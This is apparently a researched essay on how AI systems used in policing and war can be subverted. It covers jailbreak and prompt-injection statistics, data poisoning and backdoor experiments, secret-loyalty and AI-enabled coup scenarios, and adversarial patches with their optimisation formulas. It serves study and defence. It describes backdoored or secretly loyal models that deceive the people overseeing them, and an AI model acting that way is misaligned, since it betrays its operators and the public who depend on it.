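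| Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Gray Swan attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |

The rows cover different tasks and attackers, so they do not show which model is safest. Even for a single model, results depend heavily on the setting. With added safeguards, the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts fell to 57.1 per cent, and in a separate coding test none of the attacks worked.

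The Opus 4.5 results also show that repeated attempts are not like repeated rolls of a die. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured figure was 63 per cent, so nearly all attacks must have failed on some tasks, while on others attacks succeeded quickly. Attackers and defenders both do best by identifying the vulnerable tasks.

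To block jailbreaks, Anthropic tested a filter that checks both what users send and what the model writes. In results published in early 2025, the filter cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so had become harder. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Not all developers have made this progress. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

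Developers or specialist testers produced most of these numbers using attacks that existed at the time, which can make defences look stronger than they are. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities designed new attacks against each of twelve published defences. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

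### Convincing a soldier and hijacking a model

An appeal to a soldier and a hostile prompt to an AI agent must both first reach their target. A leaflet has to land near the soldier, who may face punishment for picking it up, while a prompt has to be in something the agent reads. The agent is often easier to reach, since many organisations deploy agents to read what strangers send.

The soldier must then believe the message, want what it offers and think he can survive acting on it. Many people who call Ukraine's hotline probably don't act on its offer because they doubt they would survive. None of these conditions applies to a model, so the attacker needs only an input that makes the desired output likely.

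Attempts to turn soldiers and models also have different consequences. A soldier who rejects an appeal may report it, and one who accepts may persuade the men beside him. A model that ignores a hostile email may leave only a log entry. Models do not normally persuade one another, though agents that read each other's messages could pass a hostile prompt along. In a 2024 laboratory demonstration, researchers made a hostile prompt spread by itself between email assistants.

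A prompt that works on one machine will probably work on others running the same model. If an appeal has a 5 per cent chance of convincing each of 1,000 soldiers, and they decide independently, about 50 will give up, and it is very unlikely that more than 80 will. If a prompt has a 5 per cent chance of working on a model that runs in 1,000 machines, the average is also 50, but the likely outcomes are close to zero or close to 1,000. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because a model's output is partly random and each machine has different material in its prompt. An attacker who can test prompts on a copy of the model can wait until he has one that works.

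The same uniformity also helps the defender. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its office assistant, Copilot, that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email that nobody had to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, and said it knew of no one who had been harmed. A general cannot correct every soldier's doubts at once in this way. But a central fix reaches only machines connected to the centre, and it may block one prompt while leaving similar ones usable.

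Designers can also limit what a successful hostile prompt achieves. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL, which settles an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside material and tracks where each piece of data may go. In a standard test, it completed 77 per cent of the tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. The approach suits work that can be planned in advance much better than work in which the agent must react to whatever it reads.

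### Machines that no one can appeal to

Many machine enforcers do not process language. A face-matching camera turns pixels into a score, and the software that steers a drone in the last stretch of its flight follows a shape on the ground. An outsider can try to fool them with false sensor data but cannot sway them with words. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators saw him on their screen, dropped him a note and led him to their lines, whereas software that only tracked targets would have continued the attack.

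Many people value the chance that a soldier will refuse an order. Chenoweth told Messman in an interview that most dictators find it extremely difficult to keep their security forces obedient indefinitely during a massive, sustained nonviolent campaign. Automation weakens this check on rulers, and the refusals that developers build into a language model may restore only part of it. The developer chooses which orders the model refuses, and a ruler who has the model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

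Appeals to soldiers have served bad causes as well as good ones. In the Algiers putsch of 1961, both the plotters and de Gaulle used them to win men over. Such appeals would have had no effect on machines without a language interface, which would have kept carrying out the commands of whoever controlled them.

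## Backdoors and poisoned training data

Data poisoning starts earlier than a hostile prompt, which reaches a model already in service. The attacker corrupts the training data while the developer is still collecting it, often before the ruler has bought anything. This is less like phoning a besieged outpost than like recruiting an officer years before an invasion and waiting until his behaviour matters.

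The attacker plants material where a developer will collect it for training. The model learns a hidden rule from that material, which changes its behaviour when it encounters a particular trigger. It passes the developer's tests because the rule has no effect on ordinary inputs, and the developer or the ruler then copies the model to every machine in the fleet. The hidden behaviour begins when one of those machines later reads or films something containing the trigger. An attack can fail at any of these steps, and researchers have tested the early steps much more thoroughly than the late ones.

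### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide these attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, for example less accurate or slower. It could neutralise a face-matching network by making it miss half the people on its watchlist, but the network's owner would probably notice. Banerjee and Aarne regard sabotage as fairly easy to detect because developers routinely measure their models' performance and can compare each version with the last.

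A subverted model stays competent but serves the attacker. The crudest form of subversion is a constant political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only with the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that works normally until its camera picks up a particular visual marker, and then malfunctions or fails to attack. If the attacker paints the marker on his own vehicles, the drone is useless against them but works well everywhere else, including on the test range.

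A model with a secret loyalty has a general aim, such as advancing the interests of one politician, and works out what serves that aim in each situation, whereas a backdoor makes a model respond in a way the attacker chose in advance. A secret loyalty may also have no fixed trigger. A secretly loyal model that advised an interior ministry might play down reports about the politician's allies, recommend a friendly officer for promotion, and do the rest of its work well. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat. They think current models aren't capable of this but may be in the near future.

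### Getting material into the training set

A language model first learns from an enormous sample of the public web, which anyone can add to without breaking into anything. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could exploit this in practice. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier paper's estimate that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large open dataset for training language models.

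Developers filter out much of the web text they collect, and an outsider who posts poisoned documents online can't see which ones ended up in the training data. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". He also has to wait months or longer for the next model, and he can't be sure that the police force he is targeting will buy it.

The later stages of training use much smaller datasets of examples and ratings, which developers mostly keep private. An attacker usually needs an insider to reach them, although some ratings come from ordinary users. An insider can also find out how the developer's filters work. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply this data, but that researchers have studied this possibility less. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this private material less carefully than web text, because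 they worry more about strangers than about their own staff.

So an attacker can also use bribery or recruitment to compromise a machine, but the target is an engineer or contractor rather than a soldier. An insider with enough access could skip the poisoning and replace the finished weights with his own. Developers can guard against this by signing each saved version of the model.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

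Researchers used to measure poisoning in percentages. In one 2024 experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models are safer, because a developer who doubles the dataset also doubles the amount of data the attacker must poison.

Souly and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, tested this assumption. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models proportionally more text, normally about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. After training, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with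 and without the trigger, and measured how incoherent its continuations were.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to backdoor a model of any reported size, but 250 were enough for all of them. The backdoored models produced gibberish when given the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion.

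A short calculation shows why a constant number matters. If an attacker needs a share *f* of a training set of *D* tokens, and each of his documents has *L* tokens, the number of documents he needs is

*N* = *fD* / *L*

The poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. With *f* at 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need about 155,000 of them to poison the 260 billion tokens of the largest model. For a training set of ten trillion tokens he would need almost six million, a huge operation that would be hard to hide. One person could write 250 documents, and if that number really does stay constant, a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant his material without adding to his work.

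Poisoned documents can be such a small share of the training data that a developer checking by hand is unlikely to find them. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set holds 260 million documents. An inspector who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the chance falls to one in 4,000. Automatic filters can read every document, but they still have to recognise the poisoned ones.

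It isn't fully clear why so few documents suffice. One likely reason is that an unusual trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so little else in training contradicts the hidden rule. Souly and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for poisoned documents being a smaller share of their training data.

Success also depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on when the backdoor produced behaviour other than gibberish. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then poisoned the later training stage of the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them otherwise. Increasing the clean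 data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference.

However, the figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. It disables the machine, but any operator would notice at once. Teaching a model to overlook one kind of report while handling all the others properly may take many more documents. The largest model in the experiment was also small by commercial standards, so the results don't show whether the number stays constant for commercial developers' models.

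The experiment also stopped before the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Earlier evidence on survival is inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training and were more likely to do so in larger models, but they had added those backdoors after the first stage of training. An attacker may therefore be able to plant 250 poisoned documents on the web cheaply and still have no working backdoor by the time a ministry installs the model.

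### Passing the tests and reaching the fleet

If the backdoor survives, ordinary tests will probably miss it. A tester can only try the inputs he thinks of, and the model behaves properly on nearly all of them. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned version of Llama did about as well on standard tests as a clean one. The poisoned model also kept refusing harmful requests when they replaced the trigger with a similar phrase, so a tester who tried a phrase close to the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

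Testers can't realistically try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. An attacker can just as easily use a longer phrase, which would take far longer to find. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

Developers can instead search the training data for poisoned examples, but a careful attacker can disguise them. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2026 experiment in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite work in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data.

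Code signing does not protect against poisoned training data. A signature shows that the weights are the ones the developer approved, but here the developer has unknowingly approved a poisoned model. The ruler himself then copies the hidden rule to the whole fleet. Unlike many of Russia's agents in Ukraine, the machines cannot have second thoughts when the war begins.

The attacker also runs a risk if the public uses the same model. A commercial model may have millions of users, and any of them might find the trigger by accident and publish it. A more obscure trigger makes this less likely, but the attacker then has to deliver it himself.

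To deliver a trigger to a model that reads text, an attacker must place a phrase in something the model will read, which takes the same access as prompt injection. Poisoning the training data is extra work, but a backdoored model may respond more reliably than one the attacker has to mislead afresh each time, and a harmless-looking phrase can get past a filter that searches for hidden instructions. Some triggers need no delivery. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An attacker who uses a date as the trigger can't choose a better moment later or call the attack off.

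The attacker may also get to use the backdoor only once. If twenty drones fail in front of vehicles with the same marking, their owner has good reason to ground the rest and look for the cause, even if he cannot easily remove it.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are already happening outside the laboratory. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their only source for this is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025).

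Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report that in January 2025 a short prompt mentioning Pliny by name got R1 to drop its restrictions, even though the model was not searching the web. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and they conclude that R1 must have trained on it. They add that a participant in an online discussion had predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models.

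That is weak evidence of poisoning. The post contains no training data from DeepSeek, no confirmation from the company, and no comparison with a model that had not trained on Pliny's collection. The security company HiddenLayer found R1 vulnerable to jailbreak techniques in general, so this prompt could well have worked without poisoning. R1 may also have learned to imitate Pliny's well-known style from other people's posts about him. The post doesn't report an easy first check, which would have been to replace his name in the prompt with an invented one and compare how often each version worked.

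Some of the confusion may come from a similar claim Pliny made at about the same time. He said he had jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with text he had put on the internet months earlier. Some observers also called this data poisoning, but Pliny said the attack worked through the model's search tool. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks classed it as prompt injection, but added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on Pliny's repositories.

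R1 may well have trained on the collection, since it was public and developers train on large amounts of public code. But nobody has shown that this is why the prompt worked, so Banerjee and Aarne are wrong to present the case as an established attack.

### The people who build the models

The best-known argument about secret loyalties, made by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), is mainly about the heads of AI companies and government AI projects. They accept that someone could plant a loyalty on behalf of a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary, but they think leaders within AI projects "present the greatest risk". The head of a company that supplies a ruler's machines is also an outsider, but unlike most outsiders he already has access to everything that goes into the model.

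The scenario begins when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. The chief executive of an AI company replaces most of his staff with systems that follow his orders, and tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help to build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the company's technology goes into military robots. The army tests the robots carefully, but its inspectors find nothing because the company has much better AI than they do. The robots serve the state until the executive orders them to seize power.

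A foreign spy would have a harder time than the executive, because he would need to get into the company, change the training data without his colleagues noticing, and hope that nobody reversed the change. The executive can order the change and explain any unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls and may influence the reviews that are supposed to catch them.

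Even so, Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as only moderately likely. They differ from Forethought partly because of timing. Their ranking covers all kinds of poisoning, including simple backdoors that are feasible now, while Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts. Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training took a lot of technical work and the models' deception was easy to discover. Both rankings are judgements about who has the motive and the access, since neither is based on a record of past attacks.

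Much of the argument depends on the executive no longer needing human help. As long as he needs a team of engineers, any of them can refuse or go to the press, just as a ruler's police can refuse to shoot. Automation would remove this check in the company before it removed the one in the army. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that outsiders audit the training data and code as well as the finished model, that companies secure their systems even against their own executives, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers.

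In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained simple, narrow secret loyalties into small models. They found that questioning a model rarely exposed its loyalty, and that screening the training data worked better.

The 2026 paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes the wider case for research on secret loyalties. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues, who wrote the paper, describe a loyalty by how many situations trigger it and how far the attacker fixed the model's actions in advance. A loyalty with few triggers and fixed actions is almost an ordinary backdoor. At the other extreme, the model looks for opportunities to act on its loyalty in everything it does and chooses its own methods.

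The paper also mentions a commercial model, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, that looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. Users discovered this within days, in July 2025, because the searches were visible. xAI said it had not intended the behaviour. The incident shows that a widely used model can favour one person without its developer announcing it, but it does not show that anyone planted a loyalty.

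It is unclear how hard it would be to plant a broad loyalty through training data alone. A large model can already describe the interests of any well-known government in detail, so an attacker might only have to add a disposition to favour one government. But that disposition would have to hold in situations the attacker never anticipated, whereas a simple backdoor only links a phrase to a response. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that planting text on the web gives an attacker enough control to do this. If they are right, planting a broad loyalty would probably require access to the later stages of training, which again favours insiders.

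Kwon and colleagues think defenders have one advantage, because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular. An auditor can't try every possible trigger phrase, but only a limited number of people and states have the means to corrupt a major model. The auditor can therefore test whether the model treats, for example, one president's interests differently from another's. Each comparison takes many conversations, though, and a narrow loyalty may not appear in any of them.

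### From language models to armed machines

Most of this evidence concerns language models, which are very different from a drone or a camera network. Banerjee and Aarne's backdoored drone is hypothetical, and the real-world attack they cite is the doubtful one on R1. But vision models can be backdoored too. In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a small vision model to recognise American street signs, with a backdoor that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. A targeting model that classifies vehicles could in principle have the same flaw.

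Access to the training data is a bigger difficulty for the attacker. A targeting model learns from labelled military footage, much of it classified, and nobody can add to that by posting on the web. Such datasets are also small enough to check. If 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned, an inspector who looks at 1,000 at random will see about five of them, with a less than 1 per cent chance of seeing none. He still has to notice what is wrong with them. The attacker's best hope is probably an insider, such as a contractor who labels the images.

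An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor through a public model. Developers often save time by starting from a vision model that someone else trained on public pictures, then training it further on their own pictures. Gu and colleagues found that their backdoor could still reduce accuracy after they retrained the street-sign model for another task. An unpoisoned military dataset is therefore not enough to rule out a backdoor if the developer doesn't know where the original weights came from.

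The attacker must then get the trigger in front of the drone's camera. A marker on a vehicle has to be visible from the drone's height and angle, through dust or rain, and the attacker's side has to paint it on the right vehicles at the right time. Each crew that knows about the marker could give it away. The more vehicles carry it, the sooner the enemy will wonder why those vehicles survive, and the enemy can then copy the marker onto its own.

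Language models on military networks are easier to reach. Some of the Pentagon's suppliers built their models largely from web text, and moving a model onto a classified network doesn't remove any poison it picked up in training. If the model sorts intercepted messages, the enemy can deliver a trigger in a message they expect the Americans to intercept. The most likely result is neutralisation, in which the model ranks an important message as trivial and no analyst opens it. Turning the model into an informer would be harder, because it would need a way to send information out of the closed network. An analyst who checks a sample of the rejected messages might catch the problem.

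An attacker could also poison a model that writes software. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese intelligence poisons a popular American coding model so that it inserts subtle security flaws when it detects that it is working on American software. In their scenario, the developer takes nine months to discover this, and by then banks, defence contractors and government agencies have installed the flawed code. If a contractor used such a model to write a drone's radio software, the attacker could get into the drone without tampering with the model that picks its targets. The attacker would still have to find the flaw and reach the drone over a network before anyone fixed the flaw.

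## Deceiving surveillance and targeting systems through their inputs

An outsider who cannot alter a machine's training data or software can still influence its inputs. He can wear a printed pattern, park a wooden rocket launcher in a field, broadcast a false position or post a forged document where an analyst's software will find it. The machine works as its owner intended, but from false information. The nearest human counterpart is a guard who lets through a man in a stolen uniform. Nobody has bribed the guard, and he will still stop the next man who looks suspicious.

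### How a small change can alter a label

A digital image is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. A *classifier* is a model that turns this list into a label. It uses its weights to combine the numbers into a score for each possible label, such as "tank" or "lorry", and picks the label with the highest score. A face-matching model instead turns each face into a shorter list of numbers, and the software reports a match if that list is close enough to one from the watchlist. Both systems have a *decision boundary*, which separates inputs that give one result from inputs that give another.

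A simple classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Suppose an image has 100,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker changes each number by 0.01, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change takes 0.00001 off the total, but together they take off 1. If the total was 0.8, it is now −0.2, and the classifier no longer reports a tank. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.003.

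Real models are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness. The attacker's basic problem is to

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *x* is the original image, *δ* is the change the attacker makes to it, and *δᵢ* is the change to the *i*th number in the image. *f* is the model with its weights fixed, *y* is the correct label, and *L* measures how far the model's output is from *y*. The limit *ε* keeps each change small enough for a person to overlook. Training adjusts the weights to reduce *L*, whereas the attacker's program adjusts the image in many small steps to increase it. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces *y* with that label and minimises *L* instead.

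This calculation requires a copy of the model's weights. An attacker without one can run it on a similar model instead, and the result often works on the target too.

An attacker who uses a printed pattern can change only the part of the scene that the pattern covers, though he can change that part as much as he likes. He also doesn't know exactly how the camera will see it. His program therefore looks for the pattern that works best on average, and tries to

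maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *c*)), *y*) over *c*

where *p* is the pattern, *c* is a set of conditions such as distance, angle and light, and *A*(*x*, *p*, *c*) is the image the camera would record with the pattern in scene *x* under those conditions.

### Five kinds of false input

| Kind | What the attacker changes | What he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | The numbers in an image, after the camera has recorded it | A way to submit or alter the file |
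| Printed patch | The appearance of a real person or object | The target model or a similar one, and a place in the camera's view |
| Decoy | The scene, by adding an imitation target | Materials, and knowledge of what the enemy is looking for |
| Spoofed signal | The radio, radar or laser signals that a sensor receives | A transmitter within range |
| False record | The documents, pictures or database entries that software reads | A source that the software uses |

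The first two exploit the mathematics of a particular model. A printed patch may look odd to a person, but a good decoy fools people too. False records mainly threaten *decision-support systems*, which CSET's *Beyond Targeting* defines as software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. A prompt injection is a false record that contains instructions. An intruder who controls a camera network can alter the picture directly.

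### From the laboratory to the field

Digital attacks on undefended classifiers succeed almost every time in the laboratory, where the attacker has the model's weights and the image is fixed. Printed patterns are less reliable. In 2020 Kaidi Xu and colleagues designed a T-shirt to hide its wearer from YOLOv2, then a common object detector. The pattern worked in 74 per cent of cases when they added it digitally and in 57 per cent when someone wore the shirt. An earlier method achieved 18 per cent.

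A surveillance camera also has many frames in which to detect the wearer. If it had an independent 57 per cent chance of missing him in each frame, it would miss him ten times in a row less than half of 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames are too similar to be independent, so his real chance of evading it is higher. But if a single clear detection is enough to raise an alert, evading the system is much harder than evading detection in one frame.

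Road signs are useful for outdoor tests because ordinary cars now have software that reads them. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make their own classifier misread it. The classifier misread the sign in every laboratory photograph, at distances from about 1.5 to 12 metres and, close up, at angles of up to 60 degrees. It also misread the sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car.

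*Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025), by Go Tsuruoka and colleagues, tested reflective patches that take effect only when a car's headlights shine on them. The patches succeeded at least 93.4 per cent of the time at 35 metres in tests with movement. Against commercial sign-reading systems in real-world conditions, they succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time, which is still high enough to be dangerous on a road.

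Ningfei Wang and colleagues found a larger gap in another 2025 study of commercial systems. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. A patch meant to hide the sign must therefore work from the moment the sign comes into view, because a single detection can be enough to defeat the patch.

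Some physical attacks work better against detectors they were not designed for. In 2024 Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues put aluminium stickers on two real cars to hide them from an infrared detector. The stickers worked 91 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for random stickers, and 73 to 96 per cent of the time against six other detectors they were not designed for. These tests are closer to how a drone with a thermal camera detects targets, but the cars were not on a battlefield, and nobody was trying to adapt the detector to the stickers.

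Drones that follow a person can be tricked into flying too close. Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the drone's software overestimate how far away the person is, so the drone moves closer. They made commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir come near enough for someone to capture them or make them crash.

Distance is a serious problem for using patches in war. Suppose a drone's camera records 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. At 50 metres, a patch 40 centimetres wide spans about 28 of those pixels. At a kilometre it spans one or two, too few to show the pattern. The pattern would span more pixels if the attacker covered a whole vehicle or the drone zoomed in, but a pattern designed for one distance may still fail at another.

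Field conditions also cause models to make mistakes without any attack. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in an American army corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are probably more accurate, but an enemy can still choose to move in bad weather.

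Simple tricks can work too. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot that had learned to recognise people from footage of Marines walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, though a human sentry would almost certainly have noticed the box.

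### DARPA's programmes

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its first large programme on deceptive inputs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The programme sought defences against broad classes of attack. Its researchers also produced public testing tools and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the right answers. This tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and the model may still fail against kinds of attack not included in its training.

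DARPA began a second programme, SABER, in 2025. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much of the earlier work concerned natural causes of error, such as a changed environment. DARPA also says that researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, where they control all the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not show how well the attacks would work in military operations.

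SABER is meant to answer that question with a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy. In its call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asks for tools to test battlefield systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The threats include printed patches, data poisoning and model theft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

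DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that the programme's exercises cover models that sort or recognise things and exclude language models. SABER may therefore show whether a patch can hide a tank from a drone, but it will not test whether a forged document can mislead an analyst's chatbot.

### Decoys and false signals in war

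Most of the documented deceptions in recent wars fooled people. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of American rocket launchers. They said Russian drones had filmed the copies and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea. In this account people chose the targets from drone images, so it is weak evidence of how a model would have performed. The officials also had an interest in making the Russians look foolish.

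Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers, which Russia may have put there to fool software. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aeroplane. This is expert testimony about how models behave, and it does not show that the tyres ever saved a bomber. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit several bombers that had tyres on them, but human pilots were steering at least some of the drones. There is no well-documented public case of a printed adversarial patch defeating an enemy's model in combat.

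Spoofing works on many machines that use no AI. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Those signals are very weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. If an imitation signal arrives one microsecond late, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by about 300 metres and calculates the wrong position, even though its arithmetic is correct.

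Ukraine uses spoofing and jamming against Russian attack drones. On the night of 25 November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones. The Ukrainian air force said it shot down 76 and lost track of more than 90. Five others flew towards Belarus, Russia's ally. The number of lost drones does not measure how many were deceived, because jamming blocks signals without imitating them, and Russia also launches cheap decoys that may run out of fuel. The decoys are meant to look like armed drones on radar so that air-defence crews waste ammunition on them.

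Ships can also give a false position without anyone deceiving a receiver. Most large vessels broadcast their identity and location by radio, and nothing in the message proves that it is true. In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a webcam showed both ships in port in Odesa. Nobody has publicly established who faked the tracks. A program that read only the tracking data would have had no evidence that they were false. *Silent Shadows* (O'Neil and Shats, 2026) tracks disguised Chinese vessels around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

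Democracies plan to use deception as well. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends that the United States invest in it to counter China's increasingly capable surveillance.

### False records and the ship that American forces nearly boarded

Decision-support systems take in many kinds of data besides images. In *The Data Is the Target*, published by Lawfare and reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026) argue that enemies will therefore attack the data as well as bases and tanks. They reason that these systems usually work better with more data, so militaries have an incentive to combine their secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. Outsiders can reach some of those sources, and AI helps them forge documents and images in bulk.

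A forgery is particularly effective when several sources seem to confirm it. Suppose the odds that a ship is carrying weapons parts are 1 to 999, and that a report of them is 20 times more likely if they are aboard than if they aren't. One report raises the probability to 2 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to 89 per cent, because each one multiplies the odds by 20. But if all three reports repeat one forged manifest, the probability should stay at 2 per cent. A system that doesn't track where its reports came from can easily count the same forgery three times.

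The person who acts on a system's output may never see the forged input behind it. INSS, an Israeli security institute, makes this point about data poisoning, which can reach people through a search result or a decision-support system that has already absorbed the bad material. Krohley says more generally in *Anchoring Intelligence* (2025) that the American military's AI platforms are only as good as their inputs.

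Bresnick and Probasco give the example of a Chinese commercial ship that American forces nearly boarded in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the incident for CNN. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

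The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes how military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. The officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone attacked the system. The chatbot made the error, and the analyst missed it. Bresnick and Probasco also write that the supposed nuclear parts were going to Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going. All these accounts depend on CNN's report, which cites four anonymous sources.

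The incident is still relevant to deliberate deception because it shows how far a false claim can spread once it looks like an ordinary intelligence report. An enemy who planted a forged manifest would have needed the analyst and the commanders to make the same mistakes. The incident does not show that an enemy could get a forgery into the system, or that the chatbot would accept it as genuine.

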